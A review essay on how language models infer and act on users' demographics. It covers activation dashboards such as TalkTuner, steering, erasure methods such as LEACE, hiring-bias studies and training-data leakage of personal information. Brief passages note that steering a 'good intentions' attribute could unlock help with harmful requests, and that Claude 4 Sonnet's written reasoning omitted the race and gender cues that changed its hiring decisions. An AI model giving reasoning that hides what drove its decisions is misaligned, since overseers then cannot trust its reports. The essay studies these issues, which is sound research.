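Viégas and Wattenberg argue for dashboards by analogy. Cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers because people use machines more safely when they know the machine's state. The closest example is a Tesla's touchscreen, which shows the cars, lanes and pedestrians that the software has detected. When the Tesla stops at a light, the cars on the screen sometimes flicker or jump between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg consider this useful because it reminds the driver that the software makes mistakes.

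Their main example for chatbots comes from Portuguese, in which speakers often have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used the masculine form with a user who wanted help choosing clothes for a formal event, then switched to the feminine when she mentioned a dress. The switch would not have been visible in English. They add that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if a chatbot's advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

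The analogy is imperfect because Tesla's engineers designed the software's model of the road, so they know what the screen is displaying. In a language model, researchers first have to find the right quantity, and a probe may find a different one. Drivers can also check the screen by looking at the road. Chatbot users can check whether a dashboard has their age right, but they can't easily check whether it correctly shows how the model is treating them.

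### What TalkTuner shows and changes

Viégas and Wattenberg later helped build TalkTuner with Chen. The chat is on the right of the screen and the dashboard is on the left. The dashboard shows the user's most likely age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. Every attribute starts as "unknown". Users can open an attribute to see the other categories, or hover over its bar to bring up two arrows that pin the bar at 100% or 0%.

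When a user pins an attribute, the dashboard steers the model with the control probe. The model then regenerates its answer, and the dashboard alerts the user if the answer has changed. The percentages are normally measurements from the reading probe, but a pinned "100%" is the user's setting and doesn't show that the model has become certain.

A user could correct the model by typing "I'm a man", but Chen and colleagues give several reasons for preferring the dashboard's arrows. Steering can change some things that prompts can't, and models tend to lose track of earlier statements in a long conversation. Three participants in their study noticed the displayed attributes changing often, regardless of what they had said at the start. A typed statement also stays in the chat history, which the company may store or use for training. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because the company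 can also log clicks on the arrows.

According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), the controls are meant to let users correct the system and examine it by watching how its answers change.

### Nineteen people, three interfaces

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 11 women and 8 men, who asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The participants used a plain chatbot for one task, the dashboard without controls for another, and the full version for the third. All 19 had used chatbots before and had a college degree or higher, and 16 were students or researchers.

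After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. (The researchers didn't ask about participants' socioeconomic status.) Every participant belonged in the "college" category, and all were "adults", assuming the two people over 35 were under 65. A display that always showed "adult", "college" and the more common gender would therefore have been right at least 83% of the time, so the 78% is not evidence that the probes could infer these users' attributes.

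Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. A display that always showed "adult" and "college" would score 67% for women even if it got every woman's gender wrong, so some of the errors for women must concern age or education. Some errors may come from early turns, when the probes had little information. But of the six women who had more than four turns, the probes classified three as men, and two of those three as having only some schooling. One had said she didn't own any dresses, and another had asked for camping ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that the sample may be too small for the gap to be statistically significant.

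Participants liked the dashboard, rating their wish to see the user model at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also significantly more willing to use the full version again than the plain chatbot. Chen and colleagues randomized the tasks but don't report randomizing the order of the interfaces, so if everyone started with the plain chatbot, practice may explain part of the preference. The participants were also unusually interested in technology and were asking for advice that plausibly depends on age and gender.

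Nearly half of the participants found biased answers when they used the controls. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three participants, at least two of them women, got longer or more detailed answers with gender set to male. Another woman got better answers with the male setting and said it felt like "an extra filter" had been keeping information from her.

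These are single comparisons, so they are better treated as leads than as findings. A chatbot can answer the same request differently the second time, and steering can have effects that no real user would trigger. To find out whether the model shortens trips for poorer people, someone would have to send many requests that mention a low income and compare the itineraries. Still, Chen and colleagues say they hadn't thought to look for this kind of bias, and a participant found it in one session.

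Participants did not object to every stereotype. The man who went to the Maldives was also annoyed when the model suggested dresses, and would have welcomed stereotypically male clothes. Chen and colleagues conclude that a user like him may need control over the model's assumptions more than a model that makes none.

### The assistant's traits, and sliders for preferences

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display of the model's representation of itself, the other half of the original proposal. They asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. One group saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, before chatting with it. The other group saw only definitions of the traits.

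To measure a trait, the researchers had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or detached. They subtracted the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other to get a direction b. With a for the activations at the last token of a participant's system prompt, the score is

s = (a·b) / ‖b‖

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score measures how far a extends in the direction of the trait, and the software rescales it for the chart.

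People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot significantly more, but they didn't revise their system prompts differently. Participants had also predicted the traits before seeing any chart, and Karny and colleagues report that they misjudged 11 of 15. That count is correct only if the chart's scores were accurate. The researchers had checked the scores using system prompts that another model wrote to request a trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. This check didn't test how the chatbot behaved in conversation, so a participant who disagreed with the chart may sometimes have been right.

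In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let people control preferences instead of demographic attributes. One of their interfaces had a slider from "budget" to "luxury" that set the strength of a steering vector in Gemma 2 9B. Another set the strength beforehand by asking people to choose between sample answers, and a third adjusted it in the background when a message expressed dissatisfaction. Fourteen people tried all three interfaces and an ordinary chatbot that they could personalize only through prompts.

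Bo and colleagues compared the preferences people had stated beforehand with those expressed in the chatbot's answers, which they estimated from how similar the answers were to Yelp reviews.

| Interface | Correlation with the user's stated preference |
|---|---|
| Choosing between sample answers | 0.59 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Adjustment in the background | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompts only | 0.11 (not significant) |

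But participants didn't report significantly more satisfaction or control with any of the steered chatbots than with prompts alone. With 14 people, only a large difference would have shown up. Six rated the slider highest, five the background adjustment and three the sample answers. Some who disliked the background adjustment wanted to edit what it had learned, and one felt judged when it attributed to them a preference they hadn't intended.

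With a preference slider, someone can ask for a cheap restaurant without declaring a low socioeconomic status. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) does something similar for education, with 16 people using a five-level slider to set how complex GPT-5 mini's answers should be. The value a slider displays is always correct because the user chose it, but it doesn't show what the model has assumed on its own. A user who doesn't suspect that the model has inferred they are poor has no reason to adjust the slider.

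### Memory pages

Some chat products have a page where users can read and delete what the product has stored about them. These pages show text, not activations. ChatGPT, for example, personalizes later replies using saved memories, which are short summaries of things the user has said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such memories from inferences, which go beyond what the user stated.

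For the male nurse from the earlier example, the page might contain "works as a nurse and wants to negotiate a raise", which is correct and doesn't mention gender. But whenever the product adds that sentence to a conversation, the model may again infer that he is a woman, and the page will never show that inference. Deleting the sentence removes the cue from later conversations, while pinning "male" on a dashboard like TalkTuner's leaves the cue in place and is meant to counteract its effect. He could also tell the chatbot that he is a man, which requires no access to activations. But this might do more than correct the mistake, since in Weeber and colleagues' tests, explicit statements caused far more differences between groups than real conversation histories did.

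Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a tool that extracts factual statements from a person's exported ChatGPT history, has a language model draw conclusions from them, and shows the person both. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still hand over some work tonight. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while sick, and links the inference to the messages it came from.

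Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They judged 77% accurate and rated their comfort with the inferences at 4.0 out of 5 on average, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. The Reflective Layer reads only text, so anyone can use it on their own history. But its inferences may differ from those ChatGPT makes while answering, and a user could delete or dispute every one without changing how ChatGPT treats that user.

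| Interface | What it shows | Where this comes from | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Guesses about the user | Activations | The activations, by steering |
| Neural Transparency | Predicted traits of the assistant | Activations | The system prompt |
| Steerable Chatbots (slider) | A preference | The user's own setting | The activations, by steering |
| Product memory page | Stored facts about the user | Text of earlier chats | The stored text |
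| Reflective Layer | Guesses about the user | Text of earlier chats | Nothing |

### When the display is wrong

A dashboard can mislead people when its readings are wrong. Chen and colleagues respond that early fuel gauges were useful even though their needles swung wildly as the car moved, because drivers could still see whether there was any fuel left. They also point out that a reading that is wrong about the user can still accurately show what the model has inferred. When the model suggested dresses to a man who hadn't mentioned his gender, the dashboard showed "female", which explained the suggestion and let him correct the inference. The researchers saw several cases like this.

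This reply works when the model and the display make the same error. It doesn't help when the display shows "female" but the answer depended on something else. The user may then blame gender for a poor answer, pin it to "male", and get a better one only because the steering also changed other attributes. The 78% figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because it compares the display with the participants' actual attributes, not with the model's revealed beliefs. Even Choi and colleagues' decoder often missed those beliefs.

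The percentages could also mislead users. A dashboard using the gender probe from *What gives you away* would show "94% male" for a question that gave no hint of gender. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest highlighting sudden changes. This would help because a jump after a particular message shows at least that the message affected the reading.

### Whether the extra trust is earned

Ten of the TalkTuner participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it was right about them. That makes sense for advice on clothes but less so for facts, since a model can guess a user's age correctly and still give wrong answers. The rise in trust reported in *Neural Transparency* is harder to justify. The chart's least reliable scores were for hallucination, which matters more for trust than formality does, and the people who saw the chart didn't use it to improve their prompts.

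Seeing the user model can also reduce trust. Participants who found stereotyped answers with TalkTuner often trusted it less afterwards, which is probably how a good dashboard should work. They could change a setting and compare the answers, whereas people who saw the chart in *Neural Transparency* had little way to check its prediction. A dashboard with controls therefore seems less likely to reassure people falsely, although nobody has compared the two designs directly.

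Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less concerned about privacy after seeing a privacy dashboard. A company could use a dashboard to reassure its users without changing how it uses their data.

### Guesses that people would rather not see

Viégas and Wattenberg expected some accurate readings to be unwelcome. For example, a coding assistant's correct estimate of a programmer's skill might insult the programmer. They suggest judging each reading by the old rule that speech should be true, necessary and kind.

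Five TalkTuner participants said the inferences about them were uncomfortable, and one was "a little offended" at being misunderstood. Another thought a man whose friends mock him as feminine could be hurt if a chatbot also took him for a woman. Correcting an inference can also be unpleasant, for example when a poor user has to set their own status to "low".

Monteiro and colleagues found that people were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Comfort with these averaged 1.74 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for inferences that were neither. Many people who were surprised by an inference wanted to know how the system could have made it. The Reflective Layer can show them by linking to the messages behind the inference. A probe outputs only a number, so a dashboard based on activations may cause more of this discomfort.

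The model still infers these attributes when the display is hidden, and even the participant who felt offended said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." One compromise is to let users choose which attributes appear, as in Viégas and Wattenberg's mock-up.

Some attributes may be unsuitable for users to control. Given Holmov and colleagues' results on refusals, someone who could pin "good intentions" might get help with something harmful. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), an updated version of their proposal, suggests that steerable dashboards could help keep children safe, but this would work only if the child couldn't pin "adult".

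### A profile that nobody had recorded

Activations are unlabelled numbers, of little use to a company once the reply is finished. A dashboard turns them into labels, such as "female, low socioeconomic status", that the company can easily store with an account and search later. A correction is more useful to the company than a guess because the user has confirmed the attribute.

Seven TalkTuner participants were worried about their privacy, including three who feared targeted advertising. Monteiro and colleagues report that OpenAI has since introduced advertisements personalized to the conversation. Participants in their study were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58) or outside services using them to act on the user's behalf (2.34). Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in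 2023 that providers should pass internal readings to other developers so that they could build their own displays, which would also give more companies the model's profile of the user.

The usual reply is that a provider can run the same probes without showing anybody the results. One TalkTuner participant observed that without a dashboard, users wouldn't know how much the chatbot had inferred about them. This is a strong argument for showing people a profile that a company already keeps, but it is weaker if the company keeps none, because the dashboard would then create the profile.

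A provider could reduce the risk by running the probes only on request and deleting the readings once the user has seen them, though users would have to trust that it did so. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct some inferences and restrict who could use others. TalkTuner's arrows let users correct inferences but not restrict who can use them.

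## Removing inferred attributes so that users are treated alike

A dashboard like TalkTuner relies on users to notice and correct wrong inferences about them. A provider could instead remove an attribute such as gender from the activations for everyone, to keep it from affecting the model's responses. Whether this would help depends on how differently models treat users now, and on how much of that difference comes from the attribute itself.

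### Differential treatment and wanted personalization

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes differential treatment as variation in the quality of a model's answers, including their accuracy, reasoning and safety, depending on the user's stated or inferred identity. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that to measure it, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only the cues to who is asking. Otherwise, people might get different answers because they asked for different things.

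In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) mention arguments for and against adapting answers to users' demographics. Doing so might make answers more useful on average, but a model can't reliably infer demographics from a name, so it will sometimes adapt to the wrong group. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) propose a standard that deals with both points. A model should remember what users say about themselves, and stay neutral about users who say nothing about themselves, even if their interests fit a stereotype.

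This standard is hard to apply when the same cue justifies one response but not another. For example, the male nurse's occupation is a good reason to mention hospital pay scales, but not to recommend a blouse.

### How large the differences are

Eloundou and colleagues had OpenAI's models answer the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations again, with a different first name stored for the user. A language model then judged whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. It found harmful gender stereotypes in under 0.1% of pairs, and the replies didn't differ significantly in accuracy or clarity. The rate was highest, above 2%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. These models are old, and a stored name may be a weak cue, as it was in Weeber and colleagues' tests.

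Conversation histories seem to matter more. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each PRISM conversation before questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. A doctor had checked that the medical answers shouldn't depend on demographics. In some of these areas, the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B to more than half of the questions differed significantly by the user's ethnicity or gender.

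That figure counts questions, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. Except for salaries, Kearney and colleagues measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a shift from 60% to 61% could count even though the model would probably give the same answer. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

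In their 2026 study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the actual answers that three models gave to 50 questions from each area. The table shows only the statistically significant gaps between the most different groups.

| Area | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended salary | $342 | $883 |
| Legal questions | 0.66 percentage points | 1.30 points |
| Benefits questions | 2.22 points | 4.86 points |

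Medical and political questions fell between the last two rows. Even the largest gaps amount to about two questions out of 50. Effects in individual conversations were much larger, changing the recommended salary by up to $20,000. Small averages also don't rule out large effects where a stereotype applies directly, as with the sports that shifted GPT-5's career advice.

The topic of the earlier conversation explained more of the variation in salary recommendations than the user's group did. Talking about luxury travel raised Llama 3.1 8B's recommendations, while talking about budget travel or job hunting lowered them. With Gemma 3 12B, recommendations for two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,483 on average. The average difference was $1,508 when the groups differed and $1,677 when the topics differed.

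The topics users discuss can still produce a gap between groups. Younger PRISM users' interest in job hunting helps explain why models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to a statistical model that already included other features of the conversation, the influence of demographics fell by only about 15%, so topic partly stands in for group membership.

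*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for companion chatbots. On Character.AI and Replika, replies depended more on what users brought to the conversation than on who they were. When users who were strongly attached to their chatbot asked for help, GPT-4.1 gave them more warmth and less advice. This result is exploratory, but removing age or gender wouldn't address this kind of unequal treatment.

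### The arithmetic of erasure

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of an attribute. The simplest form of erasure, projection, subtracts the whole component of h along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h·v = 3 and h' = (0, 4). The affine version sets the component to a chosen value m instead of zero:

h' = h − (h·v − m)v

With m = 1, the result is (1, 4). Either way, every user ends up with the same component along v, but the choice of value matters because later layers respond to it.

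Zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the activations for women average (3, 4) and those for men average (−1, 2). The midpoint between the two averages for the first number is 1. Setting the first number to 0 for everyone puts it closer to the men's average than to the women's, so the model might treat all users more like men. If both averages were far from zero, projection could also produce activations unlike any the model normally computes.

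| Edit | Typical woman | Typical man |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| Steering (subtract 2 from the first number) | (1, 4) | (−3, 2) |
| Projection | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Affine, m = 1 | (1, 4) | (1, 2) |
| LEACE, with equal numbers of women and men | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

Steering moves everyone by the same amount, so the gap between the two users stays. Projection and the affine edit remove the gap in the first number but leave a gap in the second. The old probe along v can no longer distinguish women from men, but a new probe that uses the second number could.

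Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can predict users' groups no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. Equal averages are enough because, under the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier's error is at least as large as it would be if every user's activations equaled their group's average. If the averages are equal, the classifier would then give every user the same prediction, which is no better than a constant guess.

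LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the formula

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all the activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all the affine edits that equalize the averages, this one changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. It also keeps the overall average at μ, which avoids the problem with zero. "Closed form" means that researchers can calculate the edit directly from averages and covariances, without training anything.

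The guarantee covers linear classifiers and the data used to calculate the edit. On new users, the averages will be only approximately equal.

### Hiring decisions before and after an edit

The clearest evidence that such an edit can equalize decisions comes from an experiment on hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in cues to race or gender. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, these instructions seemed to work, and the four open models' interview rates differed between races by less than 2 percentage points.

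Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also included the instruction to accept only the top candidates.

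Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender for 63 résumés, but neither appeared as a factor in its written reasoning for any of them.

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of made-up decision scenarios. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. The neutral value m was the midpoint between the two groups. They applied the affine formula to every token in every layer. (Dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction slightly, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't apply.)

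After the edit, the gaps in the open models were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only cue to race was a college affiliation, as in a comparison of Morehouse College, where most students are Black, with Emory University. Colleges also differ in prestige, but an edit using directions found from explicit cues to race reduced this gap too, which suggests that the models were responding to race.

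Removing the inferred attributes lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. In early trials, setting the component to zero worked on Mistral Small and Gemma 2 but left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers, which is the practical reason for using a neutral value other than zero.

The candidates in these prompts were people the model read about, not its users. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that a model could pass every test of this kind and still give some users worse medical advice, so the size and direction of the hiring gaps shouldn't be assumed to apply to chat.

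The method could carry over to chat products, since the same formulas apply to a direction for the user's gender. Instructions against bias are fragile and may also fail in chat products, where prompts vary even more. But hiring is easier, because the right outcome is the same decision for both candidates. Editing every token might also weaken the model's information about the gender of other people in a conversation, for example when a user wants help with a letter to his mother.

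### When a stereotype overrides what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to what users say about themselves. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user either stated an attribute at the start or gave a neutral greeting, then asked for six pieces of advice about things like food and hobbies. In some conditions, the requests matched a stereotype of a different group, such as a man interested in clothing design.

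Because the templates controlled every cue, the researchers could train probes for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the introductions alone, with a "no information" category. Gemma's probe classified 98.8% of users as Asian when they had stated no race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, compared with 7.4% when their interests were neutral. When asked directly about the user, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

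Stating an attribute helped but didn't always prevent the error. In Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user's interests clashed with their introduction. For some groups in Gemma, including White and non-binary users, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Gemma's advice and stories also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

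The researchers corrected this by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. The models then ranked the stated group as the most probable completion of a sentence about the user in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in every conversation. This measure favours the method because the probes were fitted at the end of the same sentence. But the models also mentioned the stated group more often when answering ordinary questions. With too much steering, the answer contained only the group's name.

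Steering towards "no information" mostly failed for users who hadn't stated an attribute. The advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than without steering. The table of edits suggests that this may be because adding a fixed vector shifts every user's representation by the same amount, so a user with stereotyped interests still differs from one without them. Removing that difference would require erasure, which this study didn't test.

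### Film recommendations with and without cues

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried removing inferred attributes. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations that differed only in cues to the user's group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap". Every conversation ended with a request for five films. They tested cues to nine groups on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs for each group.

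For each pair, they subtracted the neutral conversation's activations from the other conversation's at the last token of the request. They measured the length of this difference at layers that affected the recommendations, and compared it with how far the recommended films' plots had shifted. The correlation was highest, at 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B. For Black cues, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. White cues didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and their correlations were weak.

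A larger difference in activations therefore tends to accompany a larger change in the films. This doesn't show that the model inferred the user's race. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because the model stays on that topic, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this from an inference about race.

When a conversation combined cues to two attributes, the activation difference was roughly a weighted sum of the differences for each cue. But the shift in the films was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Part of this gap may come from the measure, since any change of wording can swap a film or two, and adding the separate shifts counts this variation twice. Testing one attribute at a time could still give a poor estimate of what happens to a user who reveals several.

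For the removal, Yan and colleagues averaged the activation differences for an attribute, took out the part shared with the second attribute, and scaled the result to a vector v of length 1. They then applied

h' = h − α(h·v)v

in a few layers of the three smaller models. With α = 1, this is ordinary projection, but many of the main results use α = 5. In the earlier example, α = 5 changes the typical woman's first number from 3 to −12 and the typical man's from −1 to 4. The gap between them reverses and becomes four times as large. Results at this strength show that the direction affects the recommendations, but they don't show that removing it makes them neutral.

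In conversations that contained both race and age cues, removing the race direction from Qwen3 8B at α = 5 lowered the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the cued race by 13 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a film per list of five. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

Removal also moved Qwen's film recommendations up to 9.2 times as far from the stereotyped ones as an instruction to ignore demographics did. That ratio comes from a case where both effects were small (0.055 for removal and 0.006 for the instruction). In the case with the largest effect, the shift was 0.306 with removal and 0.052 with the instruction, a ratio of about six. In Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

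Removing one attribute without disturbing the other was much harder. Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target attribute, and chose the most effective strength for each. The share of films associated with the target fell significantly in only seven, and the share associated with the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. The best result was in Mistral, where removing gender cut the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-associated films almost the same. In Qwen, removing race cut the share of race-associated films by 13 points but also cut that of age-associated films by 10.

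MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points, even at α = 5. Scores on a general knowledge test can therefore look almost normal even when the edit removes other information about the user.

### Traces that survive erasure

Even if gender is erased perfectly, the rest of the conversation remains. If discussing job hunting lowers the recommended salary, groups that discuss it more often will still get lower recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) also told the models not to base their advice on any user characteristics, but this worked only for the political questions.

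Gender can also remain readable among users who share some other attribute. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain how this happens after LEACE. Suppose that 80% of the women and 30% of the men in the data are nurses, and that one of the numbers in h looks like this after the erasure:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 | 2 |
| Other jobs | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

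The averages for women and men are equal, as LEACE guarantees. But within each kind of job, women's values are exactly 1 below men's, so anyone who knows a user's job can work out their gender from this value. A chat model often has the job in its context because the user has mentioned it.

He and colleagues proved that if job and gender are associated, no edit can give women and men equal averages both overall and within each job while keeping a linear signal for the job. If the averages were equal within each job, the group with more nurses would have a different overall average, unless nurses and other workers also had equal averages, which would remove the signal. A developer has to choose which averages to make equal.

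The job alone also gives some information about the other attribute. According to He et al., the best AUC for guessing one attribute from another is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' rates. For the nurses, that is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75, without any access to the activations.

The experiments used image models. After LEACE, chest X-ray data still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube. He and colleagues designed a version that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. Nobody seems to have tested this version on a chat model's representation of its user.

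Nonlinear classifiers may detect an attribute that linear ones miss. For example, if half the women have a value of 5 and half have −5, while all the men have 0, the averages are equal but the distance from zero still separates women from men. A language model's layers are nonlinear, so they could in principle use such a pattern. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still read the attributes after their edit, and they left LEACE for future work.

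### When the attribute should count

Kearney and colleagues had a doctor select symptoms for which demographics shouldn't change the advice, but demographics should change it for many other symptoms. Abdominal pain can have different causes in someone who might be pregnant, and a child needs a different dose from an adult. Yan and colleagues likewise warn that removing age could remove suitable recommendations for children along with the stereotypes, and they don't consider their method ready for use in products.

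Under Neplenbroek and colleagues' standard, a model could use a pregnancy that the user has mentioned but not a gender inferred from the user's hobbies. Current edits aren't designed to make this distinction. Karvonen and Marks's directions came from explicit cues but also worked when the model inferred attributes from colleges, which is useful in hiring. In a medical conversation, an edit that broad could weaken information that the user gave on purpose. A provider could switch the edit off for medical questions, but the model could then use its inferences again, so it would also need to ask the user when the answer depends on sex or age.

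## Personal data memorized in training and where it is stored

Erasing gender from a model's activations changes how the model treats the current user but not its weights, so any phone number it memorized in training is still stored there. Researchers have tried to find the weights responsible for a memorized text and change only those, which would let a developer delete the number without retraining the model.

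### Memorized, guessed or learned as a fact

A model can be right about someone without having memorized anything about them. A useful test for memorization compares the model with a hypothetical second model, identical except that its training data lacked the text in question. If the first model can complete the text and the second can't, the first has memorized it.

Suppose a woman's phone number has ten digits and the prompt mentions her city. A model trained without her number might get the three-digit area code right, but it would have one chance in ten million of guessing the other seven digits. A model that produces all ten has almost certainly memorized them. A model that names a user's city because of their dialect is guessing from the conversation, and a model trained without that user's data would do just as well. Models do learn a famous person's birthplace in training, but from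 many pages that state it in different words, so leaving out any one of them would change little.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, make a similar distinction between memorization, which is reproducing a long sequence almost word for word, and knowledge, which persists across paraphrases. The survey *SoK* (2023) points out that the two overlap, since a model that has memorized a sentence stating a fact has also memorized the fact. The person concerned may not care about the difference, because a leaked diagnosis does the same harm when it is paraphrased.

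In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took a partly trained model from Pythia, an open model family with public training data, and trained two copies of it further. One copy was trained on the original data, and the other on the same data with new passages inserted repeatedly. The copy that was never trained on the passages still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the text the other copy had memorized. A model that reproduces a passage exactly therefore hasn't necessarily stored every word of it.

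The same team looked at texts that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce word for word even though they were very rare in its training data. Of these texts, 54% followed a template, and the prompt usually supplied the parts that varied. Others were variants of more common texts, or patterns such as number sequences. After training on a new passage once, in a batch of 128 examples, the model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of it at best, and about 5 if the tokens were in random order. Larger batches, like the 1,024 used in Pythia's original training, made memorization from a single exposure even less likely.

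A phone number on a single web page is therefore probably safe in a model of this size. But a phone number is short, and Huang and colleagues found that larger and better-trained models memorized more. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2, a smaller model from 2019, reproduced some private contact information word for word.

### Extracting, reconstructing and inferring

How much personal data leaks also depends on what an attacker already knows. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, define three threats:

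- In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training texts and tries to recover as much personal data from the model as possible.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with a name or other detail blanked out, and tries to restore it.
- In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

They use "inference" to mean choosing from a list, which is very different from inferring a user's age from their wording. They measured all three on versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on European human-rights cases, emails from the energy company Enron, or Yelp reviews of healthcare providers.

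| Threat (GPT-2 Large) | Court cases | Emails | Reviews | Court cases, with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of the personal data recovered | 23% | 7% | 14% | 3% |
| Reconstruction: names restored correctly | 18% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Inference: right choice from 100 candidates | 70% | 50% | 28% | 8% |

Only 30% of the personal details that the court-case model produced were in its training data, so a reader couldn't tell a real defendant from an invented one. Details leaked roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the training data. Some that appeared only once also leaked, which doesn't necessarily contradict the Pythia results, because fine-tuning often goes over a small dataset several times.

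Lukas and colleagues tried to exclude guesses by leaving out every detail that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning. For example, the original model could fill in the name in an email that later mentioned the recipient's homepage, johndoe.com. This control is good but incomplete, because fine-tuning on court cases also teaches a model which names are common in them, and that could help it choose from a list without remembering the particular case. A model fine-tuned on different court cases would be a better comparison. The exclusion can also hide real leaks, since it would leave out a famous person's name even if the sentence revealed a private illness.

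Differential privacy, the defence in the last column, adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. It reduced all three kinds of leakage, but its guarantee covers only individual records, so the model can still learn a home address that several colleagues mention in their emails. Another defence, removing personal data from the text before training, cut extraction and reconstruction to 0% and inference to 1%. These figures are probably too low, because the same software found the details to remove and later counted the leaks, so any details it couldn't recognize went uncounted. Both defences made the model worse at predicting text.

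### Looking for the place of storage

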